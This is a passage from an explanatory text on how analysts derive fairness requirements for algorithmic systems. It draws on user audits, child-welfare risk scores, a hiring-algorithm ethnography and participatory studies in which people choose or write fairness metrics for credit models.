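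UnBias reported in 2018 that algorithms shape browsing, but that users apply their own practical reasoning to the results. The team also found it very difficult to trace exactly how algorithms affect people. Suppose a search engine moves an article from first place to fifth, and the share of users who open it falls from 40% to 25%. Some users read only the top result, some skip it because they think it is an advertisement, and some look for a newspaper they know. If the engine shows each ranking to randomly chosen users, the 15-point difference is the average effect of the move, but an engineer would still need to watch people to learn which habits produced it.

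These habits affect what an analyst should require. A page with seven critical articles followed by three favourable ones passes the balance rule drawn from the juror's complaint about "Trump" searches. But if observers found that most people open only the first three results, those people would never reach a favourable article. The analyst could then require at least one article of each kind among the first three. The juror might not have thought to mention how far down the page they read.

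### Users who notice a bias

Some users detect a bias without help from researchers. Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2017), in *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear*, compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three sites. One site's algorithm produced ratings up to 37% higher than the others, and the difference was largest for hotels of low to medium quality. The researchers then analysed reviews by 162 users who had discovered this. These users wrote about the rating system instead of the hotel. They tried to work out how the site calculated its scores, tried to correct the bias, warned other users and said they had lost trust.

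The group metrics would not detect this bias, because the site could mislead every group of guests equally. The users' attempts at correction suggest a requirement that the site show reviewers the overall score it has calculated from their answers and let them change it before publication. Interviews with ordinary travellers might have missed this requirement, because people who have not noticed the inflated scores have no reason to ask for a correction. For the same reason, the 162 reviews do not show how many guests the ratings misled.

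Users also investigate together. In September 2020 a student noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping always seemed to keep his face and cut out a Black colleague's, even after he changed the order of the images. Other users then made tall pictures with Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends, separated by a long white gap so that the preview had room for only one face. The preview appeared to favour McConnell whichever of them was on top. Swapping the positions ruled out the explanation that the algorithm simply favoured one end of the picture, but the two politicians differ in more than skin colour, so a proper test would need many pairs of faces. A requirement could be that, over such pairs in both orders, the preview keeps the darker-skinned face between 45% and 55% of the time. In May 2021 Twitter instead removed the cropping algorithm and began showing users how their picture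 would look before they posted it.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied this case and three others. They collected 33,597 tweets, used a trained program to remove the irrelevant ones, and sorted the remaining 17,984 by what each contributed. Tweets proposed an explanation, supplied evidence, spread the news, placed the problem in a wider social or technical context, or expressed anger. Most participants tweeted only once. Li and colleagues concluded that spreading the news and expressing anger seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and authorities.

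An analyst should not rank harms by the number of posts. The data included 11,323 tweets about the cropping case and 1,440 about Portrait AI, an app that redrew people of colour as white in the style of old paintings. Portrait AI's developer added an apology to the app's description but had not fixed the problem when Li and colleagues wrote. Li and colleagues also report that DeVos and colleagues (2022) used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops, and found that users' experience of bias in society strongly guided which biases they looked for.

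Users can correctly notice a difference in outcomes without knowing its cause. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The bank replied that it did not collect applicants' gender or marital status. This approach, known as fairness through unawareness, does not rule out proxies for either. New York's financial regulator later found no illegal discrimination and blamed poor management of the card's launch, though a journalist criticised its methods. Hansson had also complained that nobody was authorised to explain the assessment. A requirement to give each applicant the main reasons for their limit would have addressed that complaint whether or not the algorithm discriminated.

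### Complaints in app reviews

App stores hold complaints from far more people than a researcher could interview. Rezaei Nasab, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Concerns in App Reviews*, collected about 9.5 million reviews of 108 Android apps that use AI. They labelled 2,605 reviews by hand, of which 1,132 concerned fairness, and trained a program on them. The program picked out 91,974 reviews, about 1% of the total. A second program grouped these by similarity. The researchers discarded two groups that did not hang together, read the 30 most typical reviews in each of the other eight, and arrived at six kinds of complaint:

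- worse features or service on some devices, such as Android phones compared with iPhones
- missing or poor support for a language
- unfair or unexplained treatment of the videos and pictures that users post
- gender and racial discrimination
- biased censorship and promotion, mostly political
- unfair or unclear rules about advertising and subscriptions.

The program probably missed most of the complaints about fairness. Two researchers checked 400 reviews it had picked out and 400 it had not. By the paper's percentages, 355 of the first 400 concerned fairness, but so did 18 of the others. If those other 400 were typical of the 9.4 million reviews the program did not pick out, it missed roughly 420,000 complaints and found only about one in six. The paper states that the program found 95% of the complaints, but that figure applies to the checked sample, half of which the program had picked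 out. The list is therefore better evidence of what people complain about than of how often they complain.

An interviewer working through a list of protected attributes would never ask whether someone owns an Android phone. An analyst could turn the complaint into a rule that any feature released for iPhones must reach Android within 90 days unless the app's page explains why it can't. The exception might be necessary, because one app owner replied that copyright caused the difference in emojis between the two systems, and another that picture filters were harder to develop for Android. Owners answered only about 5% of the reviews the program had picked out, often with a standard apology, so their explanations are a poor guide to the full range of causes.

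Some complaints come from misunderstandings. One user asked in a review whether an app failed to translate Hausa because its makers disliked Africans, and the owner replied that it already offered some Hausa translation. Unlike an interviewer, someone reading the review years later can't ask the user which feature they had looked for.

Few researchers write requirements from what they find. *Ethical software requirements from user reviews* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2024) examined 47 studies of ethical concerns in reviews and posts. Most sorted or summarised complaints, and many offered general advice to developers, but only one had a model for turning complaints into requirements. Its researchers searched Twitter for fragments such as "discr" and "bigot" in posts about sharing-economy services. They drew a graph connecting users' concerns and goals with the features that could help or harm them.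 For example, showing guests' photographs on a home-rental site might make hosts feel safer but also make it easier to turn guests away because of their race. Such a graph shows this conflict before anyone writes a rule about photographs.

Sorathiya and Ginde attribute the gap partly to the reviews, which are informal, seldom name an ethical concern directly and often mix several. A year later, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, still cited the lack of methods as a reason for further research. For now, complaints may be most useful as a source of interview questions, one of the uses Rezaei Nasab and colleagues propose.

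### Child-welfare workers and a risk score

People who use an algorithm at work can change its effect by overruling it. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores the risk to the child. A call worker sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combined records of these decisions with qualitative research on how workers made them. The researchers calculated that if the county had relied on the tool alone, investigating every child it labelled high-risk, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points.

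Some of the original identification numbers contained errors, so the county then supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with these data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives the new rates of investigation for cases in which workers had a choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
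|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The gap measures the departure from demographic parity. Under the earlier ten-point threshold, the tool alone fails and the workers' decisions pass. But workers' decisions with the tool were about as unequal as those made before it was introduced (first row), so workers mainly prevented the tool from widening the gap. Stapleton and colleagues are cautious about comparing the two periods because other things may also have changed.

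The tool's gap also depends on the hypothetical rule for choosing which children to investigate. If the county had investigated only the children in the tool's highest band, the gap would have been 11.7 points. The researchers used scores that the county had recalculated to correct a glitch, so workers may have seen different scores at the time.

In the corrected data, the tool alone was also slightly less accurate than the workers (48.4% against 50.4%), though it had originally seemed more accurate (51.0% against 46.5%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better. An investigation can itself affect whether a child later enters foster care, one of the outcomes in the data, and the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

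Based on this case, an analyst could require the county to apply its fairness threshold to both the tool's recommendations and the workers' final decisions. Workers can tell an interviewer that they overrule the score, but none of them can see the combined effect of thousands of decisions. If the county tested only the final decisions, a badly biased tool would pass for as long as staff compensated for it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) objects to relying on staff in this way because the tool makes decisions more complex and leaves call workers to correct its bias.

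The tool may sometimes correct workers' bias. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This result and Cheng and colleagues' can both be true, because the experiment measured how the tool changed workers' decisions, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how workers changed the tool's.

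### A hiring algorithm in use

In *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman followed a large European company that had bought an algorithm to make its recruitment fairer. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 trainee places. The researchers observed 726 hours of work over seven months, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 50 formal and informal interviews. They then traced how each group talked about fairness as the project went on.

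Before the algorithm arrived, the human resources (HR) team and the managers mostly agreed that fairness meant keeping personal bias out. HR staff, whom managers jokingly called the "bias-police", removed CVs from some assessments and challenged managers who rejected people for poor "cultural fit".

The new system had applicants play games that measured traits such as assertiveness, and scored how closely they matched the company's top performers. To build it, the company tested 40 top performers and more than 350 current trainee candidates. This pilot suggested that assessors favoured extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. As the project developed, people also began to expect a fair process to predict performance accurately, treat every applicant consistently and let a human correct its decisions. HR therefore set a fixed pass mark but kept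 people in charge of each rejection.

These expectations came into conflict within months. The management programme in Germany had so many applicants that recruiters could require a score of 85%, but recruiters for the supply programme in Britain could not be so selective. Recruiters began to adjust the required score and make exceptions for individuals, with remarks such as "Can we give him a chance?" One sales manager was furious that he could not hire his successful intern, who had scored 30%. The data team discovered that one group of applicants had bypassed the algorithm and that a recruiter had used the wrong version for a week. When human assessors turned down applicants with scores as high as 92%, an HR manager questioned the algorithm and the head of the data team questioned the assessors.

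If an analyst had interviewed the HR team at launch, the requirement would probably have been one pass mark for everybody. Observation instead supports requiring each programme to have a single mark, fixed before applications open, and the system to record every exception, the reason for it and who approved it. This would give the HR manager the stability she wanted during a recruitment cycle while allowing for differences in demand. It could also introduce a new bias, because if women applied mostly to programmes with high marks, they would pass less often than equally good men applying to other programmes. The company would therefore need to compare men's and women's pass rates across all its programmes.

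Some effects took longer to appear. Umeå University's talk announcement *AI and fairness* (2023) described the research as a three-year ethnography and reported that the HR department had by then responded to the conflict with managers by redesigning the tool, and continued to automate selection decisions. Van den Broek and colleagues concluded in *Is There Fairness in AI?* (2025) that HR's version of fairness had crowded out the experts' own ways of practising it. Business Report's *How AI hiring systems may be oversimplifying ‘fairness’*, which summarises an article by the researchers, adds that the company's pool of candidates gradually narrowed. During the first seven months, one manager had already worried about "cloning people".

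### From what people do to what a system should do

One company and one county cannot represent all workplaces. A firm with ten applicants for a job has little need for a pass mark, so it would not face the same conflict over exceptions. People in these studies may also have behaved differently because researchers were present. A recruiter, for example, might take more care to justify a rejection. This effect may fade over hundreds of hours, but by then the observer may have started to see events as the team does. People who post complaints online have no observer beside them, but they may exaggerate to get a response from readers.

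Observers also have to decide what an event means. In the hiring study, the researchers sorted people's concerns using a list of fairness conditions from 1980, which included consistency, accuracy and the chance to correct a decision. They classed the sales manager's anger about his intern as a concern about accuracy, but he may also have resented losing control over whom he hired. A concern about accuracy would mean that the system should take performance during an internship into account, while a concern about control would mean that managers should be able to overrule the score. The observer could ask him about his reasons, but he might give the one that sounds more respectable.

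Some biases are invisible to everyone the researcher observes. The Apple Card couples could compare their limits because they shared their finances, but a rejected job applicant sees only their own score. If most of the 40 top performers had been men, the hiring algorithm might have favoured traits more common among men, and no one at a selection event would have noticed. An analyst would have to compare the pass rates of all male and female applicants to detect the bias.

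Observing what people do doesn't settle whether the system should help them do it. Exceptions to a pass mark can rescue good candidates, but they can also favour people who remind the recruiter of himself. Some of the company's applicants also worked around the system, opening a second account to replay the games after scoring badly. HR rejected one of them despite his high second score because he had gained an unfair advantage over the others. An engineer could respond by blocking second accounts or by giving everybody a second attempt. Either rule would treat applicants consistently, so the company would have to ask applicants and recruiters which one they consider fair.

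## Sessions in which people choose or write fairness criteria

Applicants and recruiters can say which of two rules they prefer, but someone still has to turn their answers into criteria a program can check. Several researchers have had participants do part of this work. A researcher shows each participant an algorithm's decisions and explains some formal definitions of fairness. The participant then picks a definition, sets a threshold or writes a new criterion, usually while thinking aloud. These sessions are a more direct test than interviews or observation of whether people without technical training can express their idea of fairness in a form an engineer could use.

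### Group metrics in child welfare

For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), researchers held 90-minute video calls with eight social work students and four parents. They used synthetic cases based on data from Allegheny County and reduced the county's risk score to two labels, high and low risk. Participants compared 14 pairs of cases without seeing the labels and said whether the algorithm should treat both cases the same or give one priority. The researchers also asked three questions about each of five attributes, including the child's age and gender and the family's race.

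- Should a fair algorithm ignore the attribute (fairness through unawareness)?
- Should it label the same share of each group high-risk (demographic parity)?
- Should it be equally accurate in each group at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases (equalized odds)?

Participants supported equalized odds in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43% and unawareness in 42%. The table shows how many of the 12 people supported each definition for three of the attributes.

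| | Child's age | Child's gender | Family's race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Equalized odds | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Many participants thought that age should matter, and one said that a child who cannot yet talk is at higher risk. People with the same concern about race disagreed about whether the algorithm should have data on it. One feared that giving the algorithm this data would allow systemic racism, and would have used race only to report disparities. Another wanted the algorithm to have the data so that it could give priority to people of colour, who this participant thought needed the help more.

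Participants split evenly over demographic parity for race, even though the over-representation of Black children in investigations is among the most commonly cited signs of bias in child welfare. Those who rejected demographic parity often argued that some groups really are at higher risk. One thought forcing the rates to match meant "manipulating the situation". Another wanted the algorithm's predictions to match the demographic data on who suffers abuse, which would carry any bias in those data into the predictions.

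The counts are hard to interpret because participants understood the questions differently. Suppose three people agree that an algorithm with equal high-risk rates is fair, but think one with unequal rates could be fair too. One takes the question to be whether equal rates are enough for fairness, and says yes. Another takes it to be whether fairness requires equal rates, and says no. The third takes it to be whether engineers should force the rates to match, and also says no. The researchers found all three readings in their transcripts. An interviewer could avoid the confusion by asking the three questions separately.

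Participants generally opposed closing a gap in error rates by making the algorithm worse for the group it serves better. One rejected equalized odds for that reason, while another endorsed it for every attribute but said that accuracy should not fall. A requirement reflecting both views would limit the gap in error rates and forbid raising any group's error rates to close it. The wording may also have increased support for equalized odds, since few people would object to an algorithm being equally accurate for everyone.

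Participants agreed less often about individual cases. They were unanimous on only one of the 14 pairs, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave the younger child priority and five wanted equal treatment.

Later in the session, participants could give each feature a weight, and the program arranged all the other cases by their distance from a chosen one:

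distance between p and q = √(w₁(q₁ − p₁)² + w₂(q₂ − p₂)² + …)

Here p₁ and q₁ are the two cases' values for the first feature, and w₁ is the weight the participant gave it. The formula gives a personal version of the distance d that Dwork and colleagues' definition requires. An engineer could collect one such measure from each stakeholder instead of asking a regulator for a single official one, but would then have to reconcile them. Participants also struggled to compare cases that differed in several ways. Some called a decision unfair simply because they thought it was wrong about one child, and no comparison between similar cases would capture that objection.

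For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so the study left out the people with most to lose from the system's errors. Students' and parents' answers did not appear to differ, but four parents are too few to reveal a difference. On average, participants gave the same answer for 4.4 of the five attributes, which suggests each had a fairly settled view. In later work on credit, which offered more metrics and features, people switched answers much more.

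### Ranking metrics and negotiating

Researchers at the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu have run three such studies of credit rating. All three use the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features, gives sums in Deutschmarks and labels each applicant as a good or bad credit risk. They also all use logistic regression, a model that gives each feature a weight and combines the weighted values into a score. In each study, the model's predictions matched the labels for 76% of the test applicants.

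*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) began with individual hour-long sessions for 18 people with no background in AI. An interactive display explained eight fairness metrics and sorted applicants into coloured boxes to show which applicants each metric counted. Participants could apply the group metrics to one attribute at a time or to combinations, such as age and gender. They ranked their three favourite metrics and set thresholds.

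Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency. Two people are counted twice because they put counterfactual fairness and consistency in joint first place. Equal opportunity and equalized odds each came first once. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, and only two people ranked it third. In a group this small, the order of the leading metrics could change if one or two people changed their minds, but the low support for demographic parity is clearer.

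Supporters of conditional statistical parity liked comparing people with the same job or savings, which they saw as judging ability. One participant noticed that because age affects credit history and employment, matching people on these features can hide a difference that comes from age. For example, if most young applicants have short credit histories, a lender that refuses everyone with a short history treats matched applicants alike but still turns away most young people. Supporters of consistency liked being able to compare themselves with similar people, but five participants worried about how to measure similarity.

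For group metrics, participants accepted an average gap of 9.3 percentage points, with thresholds ranging from 0 to 30. Fourteen of the 18 chose ten points or less, which is at least as strict as the common ten-point rule. Seven accepted a larger gap for combinations of attributes than for single ones, and one of them explained that more factors required more leeway. For individual metrics, where 100% is perfect, the average threshold was 92.4%. For counterfactual fairness, a threshold of 95% would let ten of the 200 test applicants receive a different decision when only their recorded gender changed.

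The researchers then formed three teams of six, spreading people with similar preferences across them, and asked each team to agree unanimously on a metric. One person did not attend.

The first team voted to narrow its options to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, then split three to three between them. A supporter of counterfactual fairness gave the example of a population in which 50% of men but 30% of women have good credit. He argued that equalising the groups would give a woman priority over a man with the same income. His example fits demographic parity better than conditional statistical parity, which compares men and women who already match on a feature such as savings. A supporter of conditional statistical parity answered that he would choose individual fairness only if he were selfish. The team settled on conditional statistical parity for combinations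 of attributes, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if an applicant complained.

Members of the second team took turns defending their rankings, and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. To break the deadlock, they adopted conditional statistical parity followed by both individual metrics. In the third team, two members dominated a debate that ended with counterfactual fairness ranked first and conditional statistical parity second, covering at least age and gender.

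The instructions made such combinations likely, since a team could win everyone's approval by including every popular metric. An engineer given one of these agreements would still need to know what to do when the metrics gave conflicting results. The first team came closest to an answer, because it said when to use each metric. Luo and colleagues also calculated a vote in which each person's top three metrics earned three, two and one points. Conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23. The same preferences can therefore lead to one metric or to several, depending on how the analyst combines them.

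### Choosing which features to protect

Participants in *EARN Fairness* could check for discrimination by age, gender and foreign-worker status, which the researchers had selected. In *I think this is fair* (2026), Luo and colleagues let people select from all 20 features. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose and ranked the features that mattered for fairness, matched each with a metric or described a new one, and set a threshold for each pair.

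The analysis covers 26 of the 30 people who took part. They chose 6.15 features on average, and between them they chose every feature except the loan amount. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. Fifteen people chose whether the applicant has a registered phone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called the use of telephone records "just nonsense". Another thought nobody should prejudge whether one purpose was better than another. AI experts who work with this dataset usually check only age, gender and foreign-worker status, so they would not notice a bias against people without a registered phone.

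Participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric.

| Metric | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Participant's own metric | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features. For example, several wanted counterfactual fairness for age because they thought changing someone's age should not change the decision. For dependants, three people preferred conditional statistical parity, and one explained that a bank should also look at the salary or savings of someone with many dependants. Answers were more consistent in the child-welfare study, possibly because it offered fewer options, with three definitions and five attributes.

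Most of the participants' own metrics combined existing ones. For dependants, some people wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. Another participant combined counterfactual fairness with consistency and expected that meeting one would also meet the other. However, a lender can meet counterfactual fairness without being consistent. For example, a lender that approved every application with an even reference number would ignore age and gender, but would often treat two nearly identical applicants differently.

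The thresholds were strict, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness applied to age and 3.2% for equalized odds applied to foreign-worker status. By contrast, Woodruff and colleagues' workshop participants had mostly regarded small disparities as natural. People may be stricter when a researcher asks for a number, or they may be stricter about loans than about search results and advertisements. Being strict also had no downside for participants, who saw how the current model performed but did not have to give anything up for a fairer one. Some began by asking for perfect fairness, then relaxed their thresholds when they considered what was feasible.

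Ten of the 26 changed their priorities after working with the metrics, mostly by moving a single feature. An analyst who recorded only the first ranking would have missed these changes.

The four participants left out of the analysis wanted the bank to judge whether an applicant could afford the loan, using features such as the loan amount, existing credits and the state of the applicant's checking account, and to disregard gender. One said it was fair if everybody went through "the same litmus paper". Luo and colleagues excluded them because the study was about whether the model's outcomes discriminated, and these participants were deciding which features the model should use. For the same reason, the analysis leaves out some answers from three other participants, who wanted the model trained without features such as telephone and gender.

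The exclusion is reasonable. If one person lists the checking account because the model must use it and another lists gender because the model must not discriminate by it, averaging the two lists makes no sense. The researchers also report the excluded views separately. But the exclusion means the main results describe people who accepted the study's focus on outcomes. The main analysis omits views about procedure from seven of the 30 participants (23%), and more might have expressed such views if the task had invited them, as the third Glasgow study did.

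### From a notion to a formula

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people to write their own fairness criteria. The researchers first explained the model and the idea of a legally protected feature. Each participant then said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers only then introduced eight existing metrics, describing them as examples that might help participants put their ideas into numbers.

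In the first phase, participants worked out what they wanted to protect, usually in four steps.

1. They read through the features and checked what each one meant (15 people).
2. They considered who might suffer from bias (16 people). Most imagined other people's situations, and some drew on their own. One was an immigrant who had been refused for that reason.
3. They picked out the features that concerned them (all 18). Nine wanted to keep some features out of the model entirely. Eight would let the model have certain features as long as these had little or no weight.
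4. They divided a feature's values into groups (13 people). One wanted to protect people under 25 and over 65, while experts using this dataset usually protect only those under 25.

Participants often moved back and forth between the steps. In the second phase, they turned each notion into a metric and set a threshold, usually between 0 and 20%. Thirteen people also decided how to weigh several criteria, for example by requiring a certain number of them to pass. A program let participants assemble criteria from menus and calculated the results immediately. If an idea did not fit the menus, the participant explained or sketched it, and a researcher helped structure it and wrote the code.

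The 18 people produced 47 criteria.

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| Procedural | 18 | 12 |

Even participants who used an existing metric often applied it to unusual groups. One asked for equal opportunity between unskilled workers and everyone else. Only two of the 15 criteria in the table's first row concerned age or gender, the two legally protected features in the dataset.

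The four criteria below use the earlier notation, where D = 1 means the model predicts good credit and Y = 1 means the applicant actually has good credit.

**Short loans.** One participant adapted an existing metric called predictive equality, the condition that equalized odds adds to equal opportunity. He applied it only to short loans:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, duration 0–24, foreign worker) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, duration 0–24, not a foreign worker)

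Luo and colleagues describe this criterion as covering loans "within one year". But the dataset gives duration in months, so the formula covers two years. The difference can change a test's result. Suppose a lender receives the following applications from people with bad credit.

| Approved by mistake | Foreign workers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Loans of up to 12 months | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
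| Loans of 13 to 24 months | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All loans of up to 24 months | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The lender satisfies the formula exactly but misses the one-year version by 20 percentage points. The participant may have meant two years, or he may have overlooked the units when he checked the formula. A researcher could have found out which by asking whether an 18-month loan should count.

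**Weights.** A second participant wanted the model to use financial features, give no weight to gender or age, and let credit history influence the decision more than anything else. With w for a feature's weight, the criterion is:

w(credit history) ≠ 0, w(savings) ≠ 0, w(gender) = 0, w(age) = 0, and w(credit history) > w(f) for every other feature f

The last part may not express what he wanted. Weights in logistic regression can be negative, and the formula would rank a weight of 0.5 above a weight of −3, even though the −3 can change the score much more. To compare influence, a tester would have to ignore the signs and put the features on a common scale, since measuring a loan's length in years instead of months multiplies its weight by 12.

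A model also fails the paper's formula if any part of the formula is false, but the program scored procedural criteria by the share of rules that the model followed. If this criterion counts as five rules, a model that broke only the rule about gender would score 80%. The program would then label this model fair for someone with a threshold of 25%.

**Exclusion.** Ten of the 18 procedural criteria required the designers to leave certain features out of the training. With F for the set of features the model uses, one of these reads:

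gender ∉ F, foreign worker ∉ F, telephone ∉ F

**Two metrics at once.** A fourth participant required both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender. Here p(x, female) is the model's decision about applicant x when the form says "female", and N is the number of applicants:

(number of applicants with p(x, female) = p(x, male)) / N = 1, and P(D = 1 | female) = P(D = 1 | male)

The paper prints the first half as a bare proportion, so a tester has to supply the "= 1".

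Three people also wrote criteria about the overall share of applicants with good credit whom the model wrongly rejects. A limit on this share protects these applicants as a whole, but it doesn't compare groups. If 90 of 100 such applicants are men and the model rejects all 10 women and no men, the share is only 10%.

Some participants saw problems in the data as well. One gave more weight to a procedural criterion than to an accuracy criterion because the bank staff who rated the applicants might have been biased. Kusner and colleagues object to fairness metrics that rely on the recorded outcome for a similar reason. Participants also disagreed about which information the model should use. One thought that a person who wanted a business loan should have priority over an otherwise identical person who wanted to buy a television, but another wanted the model to ignore the purpose of the loan.

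### Testing two of the criteria

Anyone can check the exclusion criterion by looking at the list of features in the model. But a model can meet this criterion and still treat women much worse than men if it uses proxies for gender. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* gives the example of postcode as a proxy, since it may strongly predict race.

An invented example shows how much damage one proxy can do. Suppose a bank's clerks rated 80 of 100 men but only 40 of 100 women as good credit risks, without considering whether they worked full-time. Sixty of the women and ten of the men work part-time. An engineer trains a model on these ratings, leaving out gender and using working hours as the only input.

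| | Rated good | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 24 women + 8 men = 32 | 70 | 46% |
| Full-time | 16 women + 72 men = 88 | 130 | 68% |

If the model approves people when more than half of those with the same working hours have good ratings, it approves every full-time worker and no part-time worker, so 90% of the men and 40% of the women get a loan. This 50-point gap is wider than the clerks' 40-point gap, although the clerks ignored working hours and the model had no data on gender.

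The engineer could remove working hours too, but many other features, such as savings or length of employment, may also differ between men and women. A lender that dropped them all would have little left to judge applicants by. Testers could find the problem by comparing men's and women's approval rates, but only if they still had a record of gender. The child-welfare participant who would have used race only to report disparities proposed a similar arrangement.

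The participant's criterion could still be right despite the part-time model, because she may care about procedure for its own sake and think that a bank should not ask about gender. An analyst should describe the model to her and ask whether it is fair. If she says no, she also needs a criterion for outcomes.

The two halves of the criterion that combines counterfactual fairness with demographic parity can conflict. Suppose that 50% of men and 30% of women have enough savings to pass a lender's cut-off (the percentages come from the *EARN Fairness* negotiation). If the lender looks only at savings, changing the gender on a form never changes the decision, so counterfactual fairness holds, but demographic parity fails by 20 percentage points.

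To reach parity, the lender could lower the cut-off for women until 50% of them passed. But 20% of women have savings between the two cut-offs, and they would lose their loans if the form said "male". The first half of the criterion would fail for them and for men with savings in the same range. Both halves can hold if the lender approves everybody or relies only on features that are equally common among men and women. If savings are the only evidence and the lender doesn't approve everybody, it could meet both halves only by giving up the simple cut-off, for instance by approving some people at random.

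A threshold could make the savings rule workable only if it allowed a gap of at least 20 points, and most thresholds in the study were no higher than that. The participant who wrote the criterion said she would like to set her threshold at zero, though she realised this was unlikely in practice. She might have chosen between the two halves if someone had shown her the savings example. The program calculated the current model's score on each criterion, but a participant cannot tell from a poor score whether any useful model could do better.

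The conflict also depends on which version of counterfactual fairness the program tests. Under Kusner and colleagues' causal definition, an analyst who believed that women had lower savings because of their gender would change savings along with gender, and the savings rule might then fail both halves.

### How the options shaped the answers

In all three Glasgow studies, people rarely chose demographic parity on its own and often wanted to combine metrics. However, the studies share a dataset, a type of model and several researchers, so they do not confirm each other independently. The dataset is old and lacks features that might worry an applicant today, such as online purchases. Participants were also unusually well educated. In *EARN Fairness*, 17 of the 18 had a university degree, and in *Empowering Affected Individuals*, 11 of the 18 had a master's. No participant was waiting for a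 decision on a real loan.

The options researchers offered clearly affected what they could find. In *EARN Fairness*, people ranked existing metrics, so the researchers learned which of those metrics people preferred. When *I think this is fair* added a space for other ideas, participants used it for 28 of their 128 pairs. When the third study let people make rules about procedure, 12 of 18 did so. The studies had different participants and instructions, so the wider range of options may not explain the whole change. Still, the first two studies don't show that people care mainly about outcomes.

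Descriptions of the metrics may have influenced people too. In *I think this is fair*, the program listed each metric's strengths and limitations, which the researchers had based partly on feedback from participants in earlier studies. If those participants disliked demographic parity, the description could have biased the next group against it. In the child-welfare study, where people had no such list, demographic parity had 43% support. In the third Glasgow study, two people combined it with counterfactual fairness in three criteria.

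That study reduced the risk by asking participants for their own ideas before showing them any metrics, and feedback from a pilot suggested that the metrics did not influence the criteria. But 23 of the 29 criteria about outcomes used or combined the eight metrics that participants had just seen. Three of the other six measured the share of good payers whom the model wrongly rejects. Luo and colleagues count these three as new because this measure was not among the eight. However, participants had already seen the share of good payers whom the model approves, on the card explaining equal opportunity, and the rejected share is the remainder.

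The procedural criteria are better evidence that participants thought independently. The program's menus had no option for leaving a feature out of the training, so the participants must have come up with the ten criteria that did this, and researchers wrote the code. But the sessions had begun with a list of features and their weights, which may have encouraged people to think of fairness as a matter of choosing features. To measure such effects, a researcher could randomly assign half of the participants to write their criteria before seeing any metrics or weights, then compare the two groups' criteria.

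## Surveys and experiments on which definitions people prefer

Researchers can measure how different wordings or options affect people's answers by assigning participants to them at random. This takes more people than most teams could interview face to face, so these studies usually run online, often on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Few of these participants could name a fairness metric, so researchers tend to show them decisions and infer which definition they prefer from how they react.

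### Inferring a definition from choices

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked 200 people to compare pairs of algorithms. Half judged predictions of reoffending and half predictions of skin cancer. Both algorithms in a pair made predictions about the same ten imaginary people. Participants saw these people as figures coloured by race and gender, along with each person's true outcome. They then picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

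An invented pair that differs only in gender shows how an answer becomes evidence for a definition. Suppose three of five women and one of five men reoffend.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high-risk | 4 of 5 women, 2 of 5 men | 2 of 5 women, 2 of 5 men |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk | 0 of 3 women, 0 of 1 men | 1 of 3 women, 0 of 1 men |
| High-risk labels that are wrong | 1 of 4 for women, 1 of 2 for men | 0 of 2 for women, 1 of 2 for men |
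| All wrong predictions | 1 of 5 women, 1 of 5 men | 1 of 5 women, 1 of 5 men |

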